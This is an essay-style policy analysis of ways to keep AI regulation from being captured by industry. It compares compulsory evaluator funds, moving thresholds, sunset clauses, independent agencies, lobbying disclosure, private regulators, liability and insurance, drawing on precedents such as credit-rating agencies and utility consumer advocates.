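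In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) propose a system much closer to the Gujarat experiment. Companies would pay compulsory fees into a fund, and an administrator outside their control would pick an evaluator from qualified bidders. A company could object to an evaluator with a documented conflict of interest or the wrong skills, but couldn't choose a replacement. A protected reserve would pay for repeat tests. Evaluators could also report that they had too little evidence to reach a conclusion, so that a company couldn't pass by withholding information. The four researchers belong to a foundation for independent AI evaluation, so they have a professional interest in a market for it. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* also recommends a common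 fund.

Repeat tests would be harder to arrange for AI than for factories. Two engineers who measure the same chimney's emissions should get about the same number. Evaluators have no agreed measure for many of AI's dangers, so if a second evaluator gets a different answer, the first may still have been honest.

Assigning evaluators at random also helps less if they all know the same people. Kalkar and colleagues cite research that found close social ties between evaluators and developers' staff, and similar views about which risks matter. Even AVERI, a new institute for audit standards, has taken donations from current and former employees of frontier developers, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026). Its founder, Miles Brundage, said the donors wanted more accountability. That may well be true, but a fund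 with compulsory fees wouldn't have to depend on donors' motives.

### Thresholds that move

A threshold that exempts small developers today may cover them later, as computing gets cheaper. Legislators could prevent this by tying the threshold to the cost of the most advanced models. For example, a law could cover any developer whose largest training run costs at least a tenth of the average for the industry's three most expensive runs. If that average rose from $2 billion to $10 billion, the threshold would rise from $200 million to $1 billion, and companies far behind the leaders would stay exempt without another vote.

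If a law's threshold rises with the leading developers' spending, a $900 million model that could help someone make a virus could become exempt even though it is no less dangerous. A moving threshold therefore makes more sense for general duties, such as annual audits, than for tests of specific dangers. California's SB 53 takes a cautious approach by having a state department advise the legislature every year on whether to update the law's definitions. The legislature doesn't have to follow the advice.

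### Expiry dates

A rule that protects incumbents can last for decades because repealing it takes more effort than leaving it alone. The Civil Aeronautics Board kept new airlines off the main American routes for 40 years, and Congress never had to vote on whether to keep the arrangement. A sunset clause makes a rule expire on a set date unless legislators vote to renew it.

Colorado passed a general sunset law in 1976, and most American states soon copied it. The results for professional licences, which often keep competitors out, are discouraging. In 2015 the economists Robert Thornton and Edward Timmons found only eight cases in 40 years in which a state had stopped licensing an occupation. Members of a licensed profession will travel to the state capitol to defend their licence, but most of their customers don't know about the hearing.

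Renewal can also give an industry a regular chance to bargain. The law that lets the FDA charge drug companies for reviewing their products expires every five years, and the agency negotiates the terms of each renewal with the companies. The FDA can't easily abandon the negotiations, because the fees pay for many of its reviewers.

For AI, an expiry date would be most useful on a rule that restricts who may sell a model. An expiry date on a duty to report accidents could do harm, since companies that disliked the duty would only need to delay the renewal vote until the duty lapsed. A compulsory review that leaves the duty in force would avoid this, though legislators can ignore a review more easily than a deadline.

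### A separate agency

Callander's theory is that an industry becomes harder to regulate as it grows, so he suggests that Congress give an independent agency power over AI before companies are strong enough to prevent it. Taking that power away would require a new law, which usually needs 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate. He asks how different finance might look if the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had existed before the 2008 crisis instead of after it. As a smaller step, Congress could assign AI to an existing agency, so that companies couldn't shop around for the friendliest regulator.

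The recent history of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau shows how independent funding can fail to protect a regulator. Congress had let the bureau draw its budget from the Federal Reserve so that hostile legislators couldn't cut its funding in the yearly spending bills. But in February 2025, its acting director ordered staff to stop nearly all work. That July, Congress cut the limit on its funding by almost half in a budget bill that needed only a simple majority.

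An agency also needs people who can tell whether a developer's test was any good. Dickinson cites federal auditors who found that uncompetitive pay makes it hard for agencies to recruit AI specialists. A hundred engineers at $400,000 each, the figure Karpf gives for entry-level jobs at Anthropic, would cost $40 million a year, four times what Congress gave the American AI institute in 2024. Some American financial regulators are already allowed to pay more than the normal civil service scale, and Congress could let an AI agency do the same.

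Funding may be a bigger obstacle than pay. Ball, who would rather have private regulators, concedes that the British and American institutes hired able people. He worries more that Congress won't provide the money. He cites the office that enforces chip export limits, which was underfunded even though both parties supported its work. Fees from developers, which New York plans to charge, would reduce that risk.

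Even a separate agency can end up relying on the industry's engineers, as the FAA did with the 737 MAX, unless it has enough staff to repeat some of the tests.

### Keeping market power out of politics

Callander's other proposal is to shape the industry so that no company has every source of political power. He thinks a rich AI company is less dangerous if other companies have the employees and the public's affection. For example, legislators could separate the developers of large models from the businesses that build products on them. The two groups would then want different rules and would often lobby against each other.

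American banking offers some support for this. A 1933 law separated ordinary banks from investment banks, and the economist Luigi Zingales has argued that for decades these two groups and the insurers kept one another's political influence in check. But the separation didn't last. In 1998 a large bank merged with an insurance and investment company. The law would have forced the new group to sell some of its businesses within a few years, but Congress changed the law in 1999 and the group could keep them.

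Callander adds that the first companies to enter a market also have a head start in politics, so they can lobby for standards that suit their own technology. Later entrants may then copy the leaders' approach instead of trying something better.

Competition won't necessarily make companies more candid. Callander cites his own work with another economist, which found that regulators find it harder to get companies to reveal possible harms in more competitive markets. Breaking up an AI company could also make its products worse or more expensive. The industry is already divided on regulation, as the 2026 election spending showed, so legislators might get much of the political benefit of a breakup just by blocking mergers between the main rivals.

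### Paying someone to argue for the public

Regulators can hear far more from industry than from public interest groups, as the EPA did when it set limits on toxic air pollution. In the early 1990s Ian Ayres, a law professor, and John Braithwaite, a criminologist, proposed correcting this kind of imbalance by giving a public interest group all the information the regulator has, a seat in its negotiations with companies and the same right as the regulator to sue them. A company would then have to win over both the regulator and the group. Because the company might capture the group as well, they wanted other groups to be able to compete for the group's place.

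The closest thing to a test comes from electricity regulation, where many American states pay an office to represent households when a utility asks to raise its prices. In 2014 Adam Fremeth, Guy Holburn and Pablo Spiller linked these offices to lower utility profits and lower household rates. States that created them may have differed in other ways, so the offices may not explain all of the difference. California also reimburses private groups that make a substantial contribution to a decision about utilities, which rewards useful evidence over long comments.

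Households that buy electricity mostly want a reliable supply at a low price, but the public wants many different things from AI. A group that campaigns against catastrophic risk would ask for different rules from one that campaigns against biased hiring software or one that represents start-ups, so whoever picked the group to represent the public would be deciding much of the policy. Some safety groups also take money from investors in Anthropic. A group with the right to sue could use that right to delay rivals' products or extract concessions, as opponents of energy projects have done under environmental law.

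SB 813 makes a modest start by requiring California to set up working groups that include both AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, but it provides no money for the experts' time.

### Meetings with lobbyists and jobs in industry

Wei et al. and Birhane et al. both recommend more openness about lobbying and tighter limits on people moving between jobs in government and industry. Disclosure makes private influence easier to trace. For example, researchers can count the industry's meetings with senior members of the European Commission because the Commission publishes a list. In the United States, companies must report how much they spent on lobbying and which bills they discussed, but not which officials they met or whether they supported the bills. Reporting those two facts as well would take very little extra effort.

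Publishing a list of meetings between companies and officials doesn't ensure that anyone has time to read it. Companies can also avoid disclosure by moving a conversation to a conference or leaving it to a think tank they fund. Disclosure probably works best alongside paid public interest groups, which would know what to look for.

Limits on job moves, often called cooling-off periods, can also help. An official who can't join a company for a year or two has less reason to please it now. Under American accounting law, if someone who worked on a company's audit takes a top finance job there within a year, the accounting firm can't audit that company. A similar rule could cover embedded AI evaluators.

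The patent office research suggests that a ban on joining just one company would miss part of the problem, since examiners were also generous to nearby firms that might have hired them. An industry-wide ban would address more of it, but an AI engineer would give up nearly every well-paid job in the field. Governments could pay people during the ban, as some private employers do. Otherwise the rule might mostly keep out the people an agency needs.

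### Private regulators and the credit-rating agencies

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed in 2023 that governments license several private regulators. Each AI company would have to choose one, and the regulators would compete on cost and efficiency. Ball's version is voluntary. A developer that passed a yearly audit would be protected from lawsuits over harm other people caused with its models, unless the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

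Ball thinks that competition would keep rules from growing longer, and that private bodies would adopt new technology faster than a government agency. Threatened professions would also have no single rule-maker to lobby, although they might lobby the commission that issued the licences. He would give that commission few powers beyond approving, investigating and removing regulators.

Credit-rating agencies show how this kind of competition can go wrong. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the US government recognised certain agencies, and banks paid them to grade the securities the banks sold. A bank that didn't get the top grade from one agency could try another, as Kalkar and colleagues recount. Many top-graded securities collapsed when house prices did.

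Duflo and colleagues cite research supporting the suspicion that fees influenced ratings. At one agency, the staff who monitored old ratings were more accurate than those who worked on new business, and the gap between them predicted later downgrades. Another study compared an agency paid by the companies it rated with one paid by investors. Their ratings of the same companies differed more when the first agency seemed to have more business at stake.

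Ball's safeguard is collective punishment. If the government removed a private regulator's licence for negligence, every developer that regulator had certified would lose its legal protection, so a careful developer would avoid a regulator with a reputation for leniency. But the threat becomes harder to carry out as a regulator gets bigger. After Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002, only four large accounting firms were left. When KPMG admitted in 2005 to criminal wrongdoing over tax shelters, prosecutors agreed to a settlement that let it survive. Many observers thought the prosecutors were afraid of leaving only three large firms. A government might hesitate in the same way if most leading developers used one regulator.

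In 2010 the Senate voted 64–35 to fix rating agencies' incentives by having a board assign agencies to many new securities, but the final law only required a study, and regulators never adopted the plan. The FRONTIER Act in the House of Representatives has the same incentive problem. It would require the largest AI developers to hire licensed auditors, but AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that the developers would typically choose and pay those auditors themselves.

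### Leaving it to the courts

Dickinson would leave AI mostly to general law, so that interest groups have fewer special rules to shape. He gives the example of Minnesota, which in 1901 required licensed elevator attendants, but only in cities with more than 50,000 people. The elevator operators' union had good reason to support this law, and it's hard to see why elevators would be safer in smaller towns.

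Courts can also handle some problems that seem new. People hurt by a machine often can't show what went wrong inside it. In 2013 a federal judge let a lawsuit over suddenly accelerating Toyota cars continue even though the plaintiff's expert couldn't identify the exact software fault. Dickinson also describes a proposal by the legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis that wouldn't require anyone to explain how an AI system works. It would compare the system's record with the average for everyone who does the same task, human or machine. If people drive 90% of all miles and have four accidents per million miles, and AI systems drive the rest and have one, the average is 3.7. A system with three accidents per million miles would pass, and one with five would fail.

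The objections to product liability apply here too, since courts act after the harm and a company can't pay more than it owns. These limits are tolerable when a chatbot falsely calls a mayor a criminal, because the developer can correct the mistake and pay damages, but they are much worse when the harm comes from an engineered virus.

Liability also has drawbacks as an alternative to regulation. Ball reports that victims receive only about half of the money awarded in American injury cases, while the rest goes to lawyers and other expenses. Victims tend to sue the richest company involved, which may not be the most careless. Ball also expects liability to fall hardest on open-weight developers, since a closed competitor can always take precautions that they can't. Incumbents with closed models could benefit from that without lobbying.

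AI Frontiers prefers compulsory insurance. An insurer that approves a dangerous developer loses its own money, so it has more reason to be strict than an auditor who collects a fee. But to set premiums, insurers need to know how often accidents happen. If a $10 billion disaster has a 0.1% chance of happening each year, a fair annual premium is $10 million before expenses. If the insurer can't tell whether the chance is 0.01% or 1%, the fair premium could be anywhere from $1 million to $100 million.

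CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* reports that insurers lack these figures and have begun to exclude AI from their policies. It recommends a federal database of AI incidents and a government backstop, like the one for nuclear accidents, for disasters too large for private insurers. The database would also help regulators and juries. The backstop could make insurance possible, but taxpayers would bear part of the risk, and developers would have a new subsidy to lobby for.
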